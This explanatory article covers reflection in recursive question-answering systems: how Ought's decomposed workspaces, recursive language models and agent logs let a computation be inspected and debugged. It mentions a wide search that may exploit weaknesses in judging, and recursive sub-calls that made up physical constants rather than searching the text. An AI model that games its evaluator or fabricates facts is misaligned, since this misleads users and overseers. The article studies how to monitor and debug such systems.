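# Reflection in recursive question-answering systems: how a decomposed computation can inspect its own steps

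## What reflection means in a recursive question-answering system

A recursive question-answering system answers a hard question by splitting it into smaller questions, giving each one to a separate worker, and combining the answers. The workers may be people or AI models, and any of them may split its question further. In this setting, reflection means that the system uses a record of its own work as data. The system stores the questions, the answers and the order in which they arose, and workers can then ask questions about that record, such as where an error entered or how much effort one part of the task took.

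This form of the idea comes from Ought, a non-profit that studied how far people can break difficult thinking into small pieces. Its interest came from AI safety, because ordinary training rewards a model for its results without observing the reasoning behind them. Ought (2018) proposed supervising the reasoning too, by having people think in small written steps that a machine could later learn to imitate. A system built this way can easily grow too large for any one person to read, so it might need a way to examine itself.

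### Splitting a question into workspaces

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* starts from a human worker, H, who has 15 minutes for a short task. The simplest system passes the question x to H and returns the reply, f(x) = H(x). It can solve only what one person can solve in 15 minutes. Calling H several times in a row does better, because each worker can leave notes for the next. Three calls are written H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))), where the number is how many calls remain. The recursive version lets H ask other instances of H sub-questions, and they may ask sub-questions of their own, up to a total of n calls.

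Ought's example is the question "What is 351 * 5019?" The worker who receives it asks three questions. She looks at a small context, called a workspace, that holds the original question, the sub-questions asked so far with their answers, and room for a reply.

| Sub-question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is 300 × 5019? | 1,505,700 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | 250,950 |
| What is 1,505,700 + 250,950 + 5019? | 1,761,669 |

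She then replies 1,761,669, having done almost no arithmetic herself. Each sub-question opened a workspace with the same structure for someone else. The computation tree consists of all the workspaces for one top-level question, with each sub-question's workspace linked to the one where it was asked.

In Ought's more exact description, the worker is a policy, a fixed rule that maps a context to an action. A transition function takes the context and the action and produces new contexts. If the action is a sub-question, the function produces two: the parent workspace, now with a reference to the sub-question, and a fresh workspace for the child. Repeating this step grows the tree.

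A worker has only a short time and learns about the task only from her question and the answers to her sub-questions, so nobody can build up a private understanding over the course of the task. Ought's preferred arrangement for human workers is stricter. When a worker has to wait for a sub-answer, a different person picks up the workspace and continues from the written text. This is important for reflection because if a step depends only on written text, somebody can check it later from the same text.

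Each workspace has a budget, which keeps the tree finite. A worker who asks a sub-question decides how much of her budget it may use. Suppose she has 20 calls and allows at most 5 for the sub-question 300 × 5019. If that branch uses 3, she has 17 left.

The remaining piece is the pointer, a reference such as #1 that stands for some content. Pointers let a sub-question refer to a whole novel, which a worker could not read in 15 minutes. A worker who receives "What is #1 * #2?" can pass both pointers on without opening them, or open #2 and find 5019. Opening the pointer to a book might reveal its first sentence and a second pointer to the rest, so each worker reads only as much as the task requires.

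AI developers now build systems much like this out of language models. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) put the user's text into a programming session as a variable, which works like a pointer. The model writes code that looks at parts of the text and calls a model again on those parts. One of their tests requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list. GPT-5 alone scored 0.1 out of 100. It scored 43.9 with the text held as a variable but no sub-calls, 58.0 with one level of sub-calls, and 76.0 with three. Much of the gain came from the variable alone, without recursion. This test has only 20 questions, however, and on a different test, about large codebases, the score fell from 66.0 at two levels to 58.0 at three.

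### From a tree of workers to a trained model

With unlimited calls, the system becomes what the AI researcher Paul Christiano named HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In HCH, a person answers a question with help from copies of herself, and each copy has the same help. Nobody can run HCH, but researchers use it as an ideal to describe what a person's judgement would be with unlimited assistance.

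Amplification makes a worker more capable by letting it delegate sub-questions to copies of itself. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) write Amplify^H(X) for an expert H who answers a question by putting sub-questions to several copies of a model X. If every worker asks two sub-questions, a tree with n levels has on the order of 2^n workspaces, so the computation required grows exponentially with depth. Distillation avoids this by training one fast model to give the answers that the whole tree would give.

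The training alternates between the two. At first X answers at random, so the expert has to work alone. X learns the easy answers, the expert uses them to answer slightly harder questions, and X then learns those. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, and X learned them almost as quickly as a model trained directly on correct answers. A fixed program replaced the human expert, so the experiment did not test whether people can break down messy real questions. The trained model also reproduces only the tree's answers, whereas reflection in Ought's sense needs a tree that somebody actually ran.

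### Failures that no single worker can see

Suppose the worker computing 50 × 5019 drops a zero and replies 25,095. The top worker correctly adds her numbers, but her reply, 1,535,814, is wrong because of that mistake. Anyone who opens the workspace for 50 × 5019 can find the mistake there.

Ought worries about a failure that is harder to catch, in which each worker may do her best with the context she has and make no visible mistake, yet the computation as a whole breaks down. For example, one worker might list 1,000 possible plans and ask for the best version of each, and each of the 1,000 workers who receive a plan might compare 1,000 versions of it. Each worker's task is modest, and none is in a position to notice that together they have searched a million options. The option that wins so wide a search may be the one that best exploits a weakness in the judging.

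*Harness as a Language* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder failure of this kind in a real system. AI agents worked through a simulated university semester of 1,284 tasks. That is too much for one model's context, so each agent handed the remaining work to a fresh one when it ran out of room. In one version of the system, every agent had to copy out its instructions for its successor. These included a warning that the exam questions concerned invented protocols, which the agent should look up in its earlier lectures. After dozens of handovers, the warning had disappeared. The agent that reached the exam question answered from general knowledge, which was reasonable given the text it had, and chose the wrong option.

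Designers have good reason to limit what each worker sees. Language models become less accurate as their input grows, a problem known as "context rot", and short separate calls avoid it, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), the child receives only the sub-question, and the parent keeps only the answer. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same arrangement with a stack of frames, where the model reads only the active frame.

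A designer can loosen the rule, as in one variant in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* that also shows every child the original problem. This would probably have saved the agent in the exam, since its instructions could not have been gradually lost. It would not help with the million options, because the original question contains no information about what the other workers are doing. Showing every worker the whole tree would defeat the purpose of splitting the work.

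### The reflect command

Ought leaves the workspaces small and gives workers a command called "reflect", which turns the entire tree of workspaces into a data structure and returns a pointer to it. In the multiplication example, the pointer #1 might then stand for four workspaces, with their questions, replies and links. The worker asks sub-questions about #1, just as she might about a novel, and the workers who take on those sub-questions inspect the record. She does not have to read the record herself, and in a large tree she could not.

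One of Ought's sample queries asks how much budget the sub-computations in #1 spent on which kinds of operation. The reply is a profile, a breakdown of where a program's effort went. Another query asks whether there was any explicit search over more than 10⁶ elements, and the sample reply is that the largest enumeration covered 220. Such a question needs careful wording. In the case of the thousand plans, an inspector who looked for the largest single enumeration would report 1,000 and miss the search of a million. To find the larger search, the inspector has to multiply the sizes of the enumerations along the branches of the tree.

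The third query is about the workspaces above the worker's own. A worker who has to report an area may not know whether her parent needs square metres or acres. If the record includes those higher workspaces, she can ask which unit would be most useful given the context in #1, and get the reply "m2" without sending a message to the parent. Ought treats the inclusion of ancestors as optional, so the builder has to decide how far the record extends. An early command-line version of the system had a reflect command that returned a pointer to the current context.

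Ought describes reflection as understanding a computation after the fact, but it can happen before the final answer. The worker who asks about units examines the steps already completed while she is still in the middle of the task.

Some recent systems have parts that resemble this. In *From Anomalies to Failures* (2026), an agent diagnosing a failed run can send a sub-agent to investigate one narrow question. The sub-agent can read but not write, and it returns a structured report. A small worker thus inspects a record, much as Ought imagined, but the record is of a separate run rather than the computation the agent is part of. The formal model in *Computability of Agentic Systems* (2026) is closer in that respect, because its agent can retrieve its own earlier steps from outside its local context. The history stays fixed while it does so. Neither feature settles whether small workers can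 make sense of a very large tree, a difficulty Ought raises.

### An older idea from programming languages

Programmers used the word "reflection" long before Ought. In *Reflection and Semantics in Lisp* (1984), Brian Cantwell Smith set out what a program needs to reason about itself. Lisp programs could already refer to their own code, but Smith thought this fell well short. In his view, a program must contain an account of itself that is causally connected to the running program in both directions, so that events change the account and changes to the account affect later events. The program also needs a vantage point far enough from its own activity to have it in view, yet near enough to make out the important details.

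Smith gives the example of a canoeist who capsizes in rapids and swims ashore to work out what went wrong. She needs a description of what she was doing when she capsized, not just a general description of herself as a paddler. Her conclusions must also change how she paddles when she gets back in. A debugger, which programmers use to examine a running program, meets both requirements. It lets them read and alter the stack frames, where the program keeps track of its unfinished function calls. The frames are always accurate because the program runs on them. Smith built the same abilities into a Lisp dialect called 3-Lisp, in which a program can obtain a description of its own variables and remaining work at any point in a computation.

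By this standard, Ought's reflect command is about half of a reflective system. The tree of workspaces is accurate because the workers acted on the texts it contains, just as a running program acts on its stack frames. An inspector with a pointer to the tree has a reasonable vantage point. But the command provides no way to change the workspaces it describes. A worker who learns of a fault from the description can ask again or reply differently in her own workspace, but the workspaces that have already replied stay as they were.

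### Planning ahead, checking again and self-report

Ought contrasts reflection, which needs steps that are already in the record, with meta-execution, in which a tree of workers decides each action before it happens. Instead of giving a sub-question directly to one worker, meta-execution asks a tree of workers "What action should we take in context #1?", where #1 is a pointer that hides the content of the task.

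A more common confusion comes from AI research, where "reflection" often means that a model reviews its answer. *HyMem* (2026), a memory system for language models, has a "reflection module" that checks whether every part of the question has an adequate response before the system gives its final answer. If not, the module starts another round of retrieval. This is a sensible check for completeness, but it doesn't let the system inspect how the computation went, for example which branch used most of the budget.

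A model told to "check your answer" may also just copy its first answer. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026) describes a test for this in models that read images. The researchers leave the model's earlier text in place, ask the same question again, and measure how strongly the model favours the answer that fits the current image over the one that fits the earlier text. In another version, they ask for a new calculation, such as double the quantity, so that the model cannot repeat an old number. Even when a model does recalculate, it produces only a second result, and a disagreement between the two results does not show which step went wrong.

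A record contains that information. *A²E* (2026), an auditing system for AI agents, stores each operation with its start time, end time, status and a link to the operation that led to it. An auditor can then see where a run slowed down or failed, which the final response alone would not show. Such a log becomes a means of reflection once the system's own workers can query it.

Reflection also differs from asking a worker what it was thinking, because reflection inspects only the record. A person may have had a hunch that she never wrote down, and a language model computes with internal activations that do not appear in its text. Ought acknowledges that a worker can consult the record of her ancestors instead of asking them only if their internal states matter little compared with the explicit content. If a worker later explains why she gave an answer, that explanation is new text and may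 be mistaken.

The experiments by Li and colleagues give some idea of how much a stored record helps compared with an account the worker writes itself. Their framework, JAZ, makes everything an agent reads, including its instructions and full history, available as variables that it can search or pass on intact. In the simulated semester, 207 tasks depended on information from more than 50 tasks earlier. Agents with these variables passed 69.9% of those tasks, while otherwise similar agents without them passed 32.0%. One agent with the full history had been through 69 handovers when it reached the exam question about invented protocols. It searched the history for the protocol names, found a lecture from 497 tasks earlier, and answered correctly.

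This comparison removed the stored instructions and history together, so it does not show how much each contributed, and it tested recall, not whether the system could find faults. A second experiment is closer to reflection. A top-level agent sent sub-agents to do everyday tasks in simulated phone apps, read their histories, and improved their instructions between batches. With JAZ, a sub-agent could return its history directly. Without it, sub-agents had to reproduce their histories, either all at once at the end or piece by piece, and Li and colleagues found that both methods tended to lose material. The effect on the final score was small (74.2% against 71.1%, with standard errors of 2.1 and 1.3 points), so the lost material is better evidence than the score.

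## Recording a computation so that it can be inspected

An inspector can find only what the system stored. If a worker read one page of a book before replying, and the record contains only the question and the reply, an inspector can't tell which page she read. The system's builder has to decide what to record before anyone knows what inspectors will ask. The builder also chooses whether to keep every version of a workspace, how far up the tree the record extends, whether the record can change while inspectors read it, and whether workspaces share content or copy it.

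Four small prototypes from 2018 and 2019 provide some experience with these choices. Ought first ported parts of ALBA, Christiano's early code for amplification, to JavaScript. It then built *Patchwork*, a command-line program in Python, and its successor Affable, in Haskell. Richard Möhn built the fourth, Jursey, alone and outside Ought. His *Factored Cognition with Reflection* (rmoehn, 2019) announced it as a working system with reflection "including time travel".

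### Every version of a workspace, or only the last

Suppose the top worker in the multiplication example passes her numbers as pointers, where #1 points to 50 and #2 points to 5019. The worker who receives the question takes three actions and gets the answer wrong.

| What the worker sees | What she does |
|---|---|
| What is #1 × #2? | Opens #1 |
| What is 50 × #2? | Opens #2 |
| What is 50 × 5019? | Replies 25,095 |

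If the system keeps only the original question and the reply, an inspector can open the pointers and see that the reply is wrong, but cannot tell whether the worker made an arithmetic mistake or guessed without opening #2. Redoing the multiplication is enough to fix an arithmetic mistake, but a guess might mean that the instructions to workers need changing.

Patchwork records only some of a worker's actions. Its workspaces hold the question, the worker's notes and her sub-questions. A context is a view of a workspace that also includes the set of pointers she has opened. Each workspace links to its previous version, so an inspector can compare the two and infer that the worker asked a sub-question or changed her notes. Opening a pointer changes the context but not the workspace, so the inspector cannot tell that it happened. Ought calls inspection through workspace history "a weak form of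 reflection" and suggests also storing the history of contexts, accessible through its own pointer.

The ALBA port probably avoids the problem because its workspace is a running list of what the worker observed and did. She types commands such as "ask", "reply", "view" (which opens a pointer), and "reflect" (which gives her a pointer to her current context). Since the list includes her "view" commands, the pointer from "reflect" should lead to a text that shows what she opened. Every earlier version of the workspace is then the same list, cut off at an earlier line.

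Saving only the final state is simpler and takes less space, but some systems discard nearly everything before the run ends. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, a run starts with one context on a stack. Each call adds another context, which is removed when the call returns its answer. Only the original context remains at the end, so a stack saved at that point would not include the intermediate work.

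A builder can sometimes reconstruct what each worker saw instead of storing a separate copy. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* uses a function Π, which takes the complete text produced so far and returns the part the model can see. If the builder keeps the complete text and the rule Π, anyone can compute what the model saw at step t as Π(x_t), where x_t is the complete text at that step. This is easy when the rule is "show the active frame". If a model summarizes the earlier text instead, running it again may produce a different summary, so the builder should save the summary itself.

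*AgentTether* (2026), a system for diagnosing failures in AI agents, keeps a more thorough record. Without changing the agent's code, it intercepts every model call, tool call and response from the environment, and saves their full content in order. It then groups these events into units with four parts: the context the agent had, its written reasoning, its action, and the result. An inspector can therefore see what context the agent had when it acted, which Patchwork loses.

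Möhn got a full history for Jursey by using the Datomic database, which, according to *Datomic Local*, never overwrites anything. Each change adds new facts to a log, and a program can query the database as it stood after any earlier change. With a conventional database, Möhn would have had to build a way to retrieve earlier states. Implementing all of reflection on Patchwork's model took less than a person-month.

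### How far up the tree the record reaches

A record of a worker's computation needs to include her descendants' work, because she relied on their answers. Patchwork gives her two pointers for each sub-question, $a1 for the answer and $w1 for the workspace that produced it. Its workspaces have no built-in link to the parent. On the plainest reading, the ALBA port's reflect command likewise covers the worker's own workspace but not her parent's.

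Including ancestors would help inspectors as well as workers. A worker may need to know whether her parent wants acres or square metres, and if she picks the wrong unit, an inspector can recognise the problem only by reading the parent's workspace.

Steps become harder to check when workers can look beyond their own workspaces. A worker who can see only her own small workspace must have based her reply on the text there. If she can also look at everything above her, an inspector may have to consider all of that as well. A list of the pointers she opened would narrow this down, which is another reason to store it.

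A compromise is to let the parent decide which records to pass on. In Patchwork, a worker can include a pointer to an existing workspace in a new sub-question, which makes her choice visible. If she worded a question badly, for instance, she can ask a better one and attach the record of the earlier attempt so that the new workers can reuse parts of it.

### A fixed snapshot or a live view

A worker may call "reflect" while other branches are still running. If her inspectors had a live view of the tree, even simple questions would be difficult to answer. Suppose the tree has four workspaces and she asks how many there are. Her question opens a fifth workspace, and the inspector there may open a sixth by delegating part of the count, so the inspectors end up counting their own work. A fixed snapshot avoids this because it contains four workspaces no matter how many people inspect it.

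Inspectors who look at a live tree at different times may also report inconsistent figures. One might add up the budget before a branch finishes, while another counts its workspaces afterwards. A worker who divides the budget by the number of workspaces would then get an average that was never true of the computation.

Ought has a broader reason to prefer data that cannot change. It wants each worker to return whatever is most helpful to the worker who asked, and this instruction becomes unclear if the answering worker's actions can also affect distant parts of the tree. Möhn also found a practical advantage in unchanging data. Datomic treats the database at one moment as a fixed value. A programmer can pass this value to a pure function, whose output depends only on its input, so the same question about the same snapshot always has the same answer.

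Snapshots, however, go out of date. An inspector meant to stop a runaway search needs recent information, and Zhang and colleagues mention exploding sub-call costs as a risk in their recursive system. Taking new snapshots at intervals would help, and each inspector would still read a fixed record. In Patchwork, a worker who opens a pointer to unfinished work has to wait until the result is ready, so it seems an inspector could not use $w1 to find out why a branch is taking so long.

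Inspectors also need a place to record their findings. The diagnostic agent in *From Anomalies to Failures* has read-only access to the trace of the failed run and builds a separate graph of errors that it can revise. These records may need to be inspected later too. Morgan (2013), in a doctoral thesis at MIT, built a system that automatically keeps audit trails for all processes, including those that analyse audit trails. This need not become circular if inspectors read snapshots, because an inspector's own work appears only in a later snapshot.

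### Copies or shared content

In Patchwork, workspaces that refer to the same novel share one stored copy of it. When a worker writes something that is already in the store, the store returns the address of the existing text instead of saving it again. This saves space and makes it easier to recognise when two workspaces are the same.

Möhn chose copying for Jursey and found that it worked well, as did local pointer names, where #1 in one workspace has no connection with #1 in another. Möhn gives no reasons in the list of lessons, but the two choices probably support each other. If a workspace has its own copies and names, an inspector can read it without knowing what names the rest of the system uses.

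If nobody can change stored text, inspectors find the same content whether workspaces keep separate copies or share one, and the choice mostly affects resource use and naming. Sharing can make it harder to tell where an answer came from. If two workers independently reply 1,505,700, the store holds one text with two references to it, and an inspector has to look at both workspaces to see that both workers did the calculation.

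Contexts did not work well in Jursey, and again Möhn's list does not explain why. It may be because they add a second layer with its own history. A workspace records what a worker wrote and a context records what she could see, so a system with full reflection has to store both and keep them consistent.

### Why caching makes reflection harder

These systems take many small steps, many of them repetitive. Caching stores each action with what the worker saw and reuses the action whenever the same view recurs. This relies on Ought's assumption that a worker follows a fixed rule.

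Pointers make caching much more effective, because an action taken without opening a pointer applies to anything that could be behind it. Ought's example is the question "What is the length of list #1?" The worker first asks whether #1 is empty. If it is, she replies 0. If not, she asks for the rest of the list without its first item, asks how long that is, asks for the sum of 1 and the result, and replies with that sum. This adds up to six different actions. A list of 1,000 items requires 5,002 actions of this kind, and the cache can supply all but six of them. (The workers who test for emptiness, remove the first item and add 1 have actions of their own.)

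Ought reported in a progress update that Derek Elkins used Affable, a program he wrote, to evaluate expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language. After people had worked through two small expressions, the cached actions were enough to evaluate every other expression automatically. Affable can export these actions as Haskell code, and Elkins confirmed that they were correct by reading the code. The cache was therefore useful as a record by itself, and it was much shorter than the trees it could generate.

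Affable also keeps all its state in an SQL database, which other programs can query. Ought expected this to help with diagnostics and with reflection, which was then a planned feature.

Caching fails when the worker's view includes details that keep changing. For example, a worker with 20 calls left and a worker with 19 left see different contexts, even if their questions are the same. Patchwork has no budgets, but its developers foresaw this problem. They suggested rounding budgets to the nearest power of 10, or putting them behind a pointer so that a worker sees the number only if she needs it. They also considered replacing exact matching with a system that predicts actions for similar contexts.

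Möhn found that Jursey's basic form of reflection did not fit well with automation. Fixing this seemed possible, but it would have complicated the program and its interface, and Möhn thought it too much work for an insignificant feature. Möhn does not say in the lessons what went wrong, but the problem with budgets suggests an explanation. A record contains many details that vary between runs, such as the order in which branches finished. These details cause trouble only when an inspector opens the pointer to the record, because they then become part of her view and the cache is unlikely to contain a matching action.

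If this is right, Ought's remedies for budgets should help with reflection too. An inspector who needs to know about large searches could ask whether any search covered more than a million options. The reply is yes or no, so the cache needs only two entries for her next step. Somebody still has to read the details to answer, but the variation in those details stays in the lower workspaces.

Caching can also mislead inspectors. Suppose the cache stores the wrong reply 25,095 for the question "What is 50 × 5019?" Every later computation that asks the question in the same form will get that reply. An inspector who finds it in 40 places might conclude that it must be right, even though only one person worked it out. To prevent this, the record should mark each reused action and identify the workspace it came from.

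### Traces for people to read

Ought later built the Interactive Composition Explorer (ICE), a tool for programs that call language models. *Factored Cognition Primer* (Stuhlmüller, Reppert and Stebbing, 2022) explains how to use it. The programmer writes a "recipe" that divides up a task, and ICE saves a trace of each run and shows it on a web page as a tree of function calls. A person can click on any call to see its inputs, output and source code, and can read the exact prompt that went to the model.

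One recipe answers the question "What is the effect of creatine on cognition?" by breaking it into sub-questions. Without sub-questions, the model's answer was that creatine improves cognition in people with dementia. With one level of sub-questions, the answer was that the evidence is mixed, and with two levels, it was that the effect is inconclusive. The trace shows which sub-answers were in the model's prompt for each answer.

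ICE automatically traces asynchronous functions, which can run in parallel and include most model calls, but it skips ordinary functions on the assumption that they are simple and fast. In one early recipe, an ordinary function writes the prompt, so the trace has no entry for that function. A programmer who finds a badly worded prompt in the trace has to look for the cause in the code. The trace is for the programmer, and the models in these recipes see only their prompts.

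The software for recursive language models (RLMs) keeps a similar log. According to the RLM documentation, each entry covers one turn and includes the prompt, the model's response, the code it wrote, the output, any sub-calls with their replies, the number of tokens and the time taken. A viewer displays the log as a tree. Logging is optional, and a run without it leaves no record to inspect later.

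*Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) repeated some of the experiments on recursive language models and found that deeper recursion made the results slower and less accurate. The raw logs showed several causes, which the final answers alone would not have distinguished. Some sub-calls made up physical constants instead of searching the text, and models confused their working notes with the final output. Others kept making new calls to verify answers they already had. One run took more than 12 minutes and printed a long derivation instead of an answer in the requested format.

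Records from systems with several agents need additional information. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) argues that a trace should show which agent acted, how agents passed work to each other, the results of any safety filters, and the timing and status of each step. A typical run in its experiments produced tens to a few hundred entries, few enough for one person to read. The researchers had planted faults in the runs, so they removed any fields that would reveal the faults before releasing the traces.

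Developers also alter records to make training data. In *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), researchers wanted to teach a model to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh call. A teacher model produced 2,809 calls, and the final training set contained 2,479 dialogues. When the teacher solved its task, the researchers added two scripted turns, one to hand over the next task and one to submit the stored answer. The calls that received those tasks were fake, and a program supplied their answers. This is reasonable for training, but a reader who took the dialogues for an accurate record would wrongly conclude that the teacher had delegated work. An archive for inspection should keep the original run separate from any edited version.

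### Records that a model can query

The recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues can query part of their own work, because the programming session that holds the user's text also holds any results the model has saved. The model can search these results or pass them to a sub-call. Its view of its past turns is limited to the code it wrote and a short extract of what the code printed. A sub-call returns its answer without the steps that led to it.

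Zhang and colleagues note that the top model's history could also become a variable, but they prefer to limit the number of turns. If each turn adds at most c tokens to a context window of K tokens, the model has at most K/c turns. GPT-5 has a window of 272,000 tokens, so at 2,000 tokens per turn it would have at most 136 turns. Each turn can start any number of sub-calls, so the total work can be far larger than the history in the model's context.

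The software package for *Recursive Language Models (RLMs)* has since moved closer to reflection. Its June 2026 release includes an option that keeps a session open between requests and stores numbered versions of each context and history. While working on a later request, the model can use code to search the history of an earlier one. Each stored history amounts to a fixed snapshot of a finished computation, although it probably omits the inner steps of sub-calls, since the top model never received them. Another option summarises the history as it grows, which saves space but may remove detail an inspector needs.

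*RLM*, a version for the programming framework DSPy, shows the model its previous turns as it works, with each output cut to 10,000 characters by default. The programmer receives a list of the reasoning, code and output from every turn. The list has no separate entries for sub-calls, so their replies appear only if the code printed them. If the model runs out of turns without submitting an answer, a separate step produces one from the whole history, but does not look for mistakes.

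Programs can read these records too. The SRLM method in *lm repl*, another version of the recursive software, runs several candidates, logs each one, and estimates confidence from the logs. This automates one fixed use of the record, whereas Ought's workers could ask any question they could put into words.

The existing software has most of what a fuller form of reflection would need. The log contains the sub-calls, and the programming session can store any text as a variable. A builder could load the log of a finished run into a new session and let the model query it, much as JAZ does with an agent's history. The model could then open the sub-call that returned 25,095 and read the prompt that sub-call received.

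## Finding the step where an answer went wrong

Suppose a system has kept a full record of its work, and somebody notices that the final answer is wrong. In the multiplication example, the top worker replied 1,535,814 when the product is 1,761,669. An inspector has to find the workspace where the mistake entered. On any workspace, she can do a truth check, judging whether the answer there is correct, or an inference check, judging whether the answer follows from the sub-answers the worker used.

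The two checks can give different results for the same workspace. The top worker's reply fails a truth check, but it passes an inference check because it follows from the numbers she received. The worker on 50 × 5019 had no sub-answers, so the two checks are equivalent for her, and her reply of 25,095 fails both.

An inference check needs only the text of one workspace, so many inspectors can work on different parts of the tree at once. A truth check needs someone who can tell whether a sub-answer is right, however the system arrived at it. Judging this is easy for 300 × 5019 but much harder for a question like "Will this company still be profitable in ten years?" People usually split up a question because nobody could answer it directly, so truth checks tend to be hardest near the top of the tree.

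Truth checks make up for this by ruling out more workspaces at once. If the answer to 300 × 5019 is right, the inspector can skip every workspace beneath it, because any mistakes there didn't make the final answer wrong. A workspace can pass an inference check even when its sub-answers are wrong, so passing doesn't let her skip the workspaces beneath it.

### Algorithmic debugging

Programmers have a method for searching with truth checks that goes back to *Algorithmic program debugging* (Shapiro, 1982). A running program also produces a tree, since each procedure calls others and combines what they return. The debugger records this tree, prompts the programmer to say whether particular calls returned what she intended, and uses her replies to narrow the search.

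MacLarty, Somogyi and Brown, in *Divide-and-query and subterm dependency tracking in the Mercury declarative debugger*, locate a bug where the parent is wrong and all its children are right. If the final answer is wrong, such a place must exist, and the inspector can find it by starting at the top and looking for a wrong sub-answer. When she finds one, she moves to its workspace and looks again. Because the tree is finite, she eventually reaches a wrong answer with no wrong sub-answers, and an error must have entered there.

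This top-down search is slow if the tree is deep. Shapiro's alternative, divide-and-query, picks a workspace whose branch contains about half of the remaining suspects. If the answer there is wrong, the branch contains a fault and the inspector continues inside it; otherwise, she discards the branch. Suppose 1,023 workers form a chain in which each asks the next a single sub-question. A top-down search could take 1,022 truth checks, while divide-and-query needs no more than 10.

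MacLarty and colleagues list several advantages of the method, including an upper limit on the effort and less for the programmer to remember, but say it is not widely used. It works well only for purely declarative programs, where calls have no side effects, and the debugger's questions may be difficult to answer. Ought's trees largely avoid side effects, because a worker influences others only through her questions and replies. Difficult questions are a bigger problem for Ought than for programmers, who at least know what their programs are supposed to do.

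### A search through 1,023 workspaces

Suppose every worker in a ten-level tree asks two sub-questions, except those in the bottom row, who answer directly. The tree has 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 workspaces. One worker makes a mistake, which also makes every answer above hers wrong.

In a top-down search, the inspector checks the two answers below the top one, moves to whichever is wrong, and repeats. Getting from the top to the bottom takes nine moves with at most two checks each, so she needs at most 18 truth checks. She can often skip the second check because the first answer is wrong, and the average over all possible positions of the fault is about 13. Divide-and-query takes about 12 checks in the worst case, so it saves much less here than in the chain.

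With inference checks, she learns nothing about the others when one workspace passes. She may have to check all 1,023, and on average she would check about half.

Inspectors also make mistakes. If each truth check is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all 18 are right is 0.95^18, or about 40%. For 12 checks it is about 54%. If inference checks are equally reliable, an inspector who did all 1,023 would wrongly flag about 51 sound workspaces and then have to work out which of the flagged workspaces contained the real fault.

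Using both kinds of check makes the search more robust. Suppose the inspector wrongly accepts the answer from the faulty branch. Both sub-answers look right to her, so she stops too early and blames their parent. An inference check on the parent takes little work and shows that the parent's answer does follow from its sub-answers. She then knows that one of her truth checks was wrong, though not which one. Repeating each check and taking a vote can also help, as long as the inspectors don't all make the same mistake.

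### Faults that the search misses

If a tree has several faults, the search still finds a real one, but only one. The final answer may still be wrong after somebody corrects that fault, and the inspector then has to start again. Multiple faults are likely to be common. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), annotators went through 50 failed runs of AI agents and found 381 errors, or 7.62 per run. Each run had one critical error that explained its failure. Of the other 331 errors, the agents later repaired 61.9%, and 31.4% persisted to the end. The remaining 6.6% went uncorrected but did no harm. For example, one agent miscounted search results, but no later step used the count.

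When several errors together cause a failure, *DCFA* (2026) defines the decisive error as the one whose correction restores the right outcome or, if no single correction is enough, the one whose correction reduces the failure most. Suppose the reply for 300 × 5019 is 100,000 too low and the reply for 50 × 5019 is 225,855 too low. The second error is decisive by this definition, but the system has to fix both to get the right product.

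Errors can also cancel out. If one worker replies 1,505,800 for 300 × 5019, which is 100 too high, and another replies 250,850 for 50 × 5019, which is 100 too low, the top worker still gets 1,761,669. Her answer passes a truth check, so nobody looks further. If this happened in the middle of a larger tree, the inspector would discard a branch that contains two faults. That does no harm to the current question, but the system may have cached both replies and could reuse either one where its error doesn't cancel. Inference checks on the two workspaces would catch both errors.

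A bad decomposition is harder to find with inference checks. Suppose a worker has to name the cheapest way to travel between two cities. She asks what the train costs (£60) and what the bus costs (£25), and she recommends the bus. She never asks about flights, and there is one for £20. Both sub-answers are true and she compared them correctly, so an inspector who sees only this workspace will probably find nothing wrong. A strict inspector might object that she never asked what other options exist, but few workspaces would meet that standard. Someone who knows about the flight can trace the error to this workspace with a truth check, because the reply is wrong and the sub-answers are right.

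Ought recognises this risk. A worker can reduce her responsibility by passing on most of a task, but she still has to divide it well. If she divides it badly and doesn't tell her parent how much to rely on the result, the flaw can affect the whole computation. AI agents have a similar problem. A review, *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), describes an analysis of 10,000 agent runs in which a poorly specified plan did more damage than no plan.

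### How often AI models find the faulty step

Researchers have begun to test AI models as inspectors, mostly by giving them records of failed agent runs and asking them to name the step that caused the failure. These records are usually a single sequence of steps, not a tree. Many of the tests use Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of failures in multi-agent systems, or borrow its definition of a decisive error. A step is decisive if correcting its action, and letting the rest of the run unfold correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The model has to find the earliest such step.

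Recent models identify the faulty step in about half of short failed runs. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, tested eleven models on 126 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven, naming the right step in 45.2% of runs, against 11.9% for random guessing. In a separate test on the same runs, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45.2% and 50.0%. Runs in this part of the benchmark average fewer than nine steps. The models saw at most 1,500 characters of each step, so they may have missed some of the evidence.

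This is still a clear improvement over the best step accuracies when Who&When appeared. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives those as 25.5% and 8.8% on the two parts of Who&When.

Zhao and colleagues also tried other ways of questioning the models, including a binary search that repeatedly halves the record, but these rarely helped. Halving works in Shapiro's method because one answer summarises a whole branch. Halving may have been of little use here because half of a sequence has no such answer to check.

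Finding the critical step is much harder in longer runs. Qi and colleagues asked seven models to find it in 869 failed runs from seven sources. Average accuracy ranged from 20.0% for GPT-5.4 to 31.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On coding runs with an average of 120 steps, no model got above 17.5%. People find the coding runs difficult too. Annotators' agreement was 0.91 for customer-service runs and 0.67 for the coding runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

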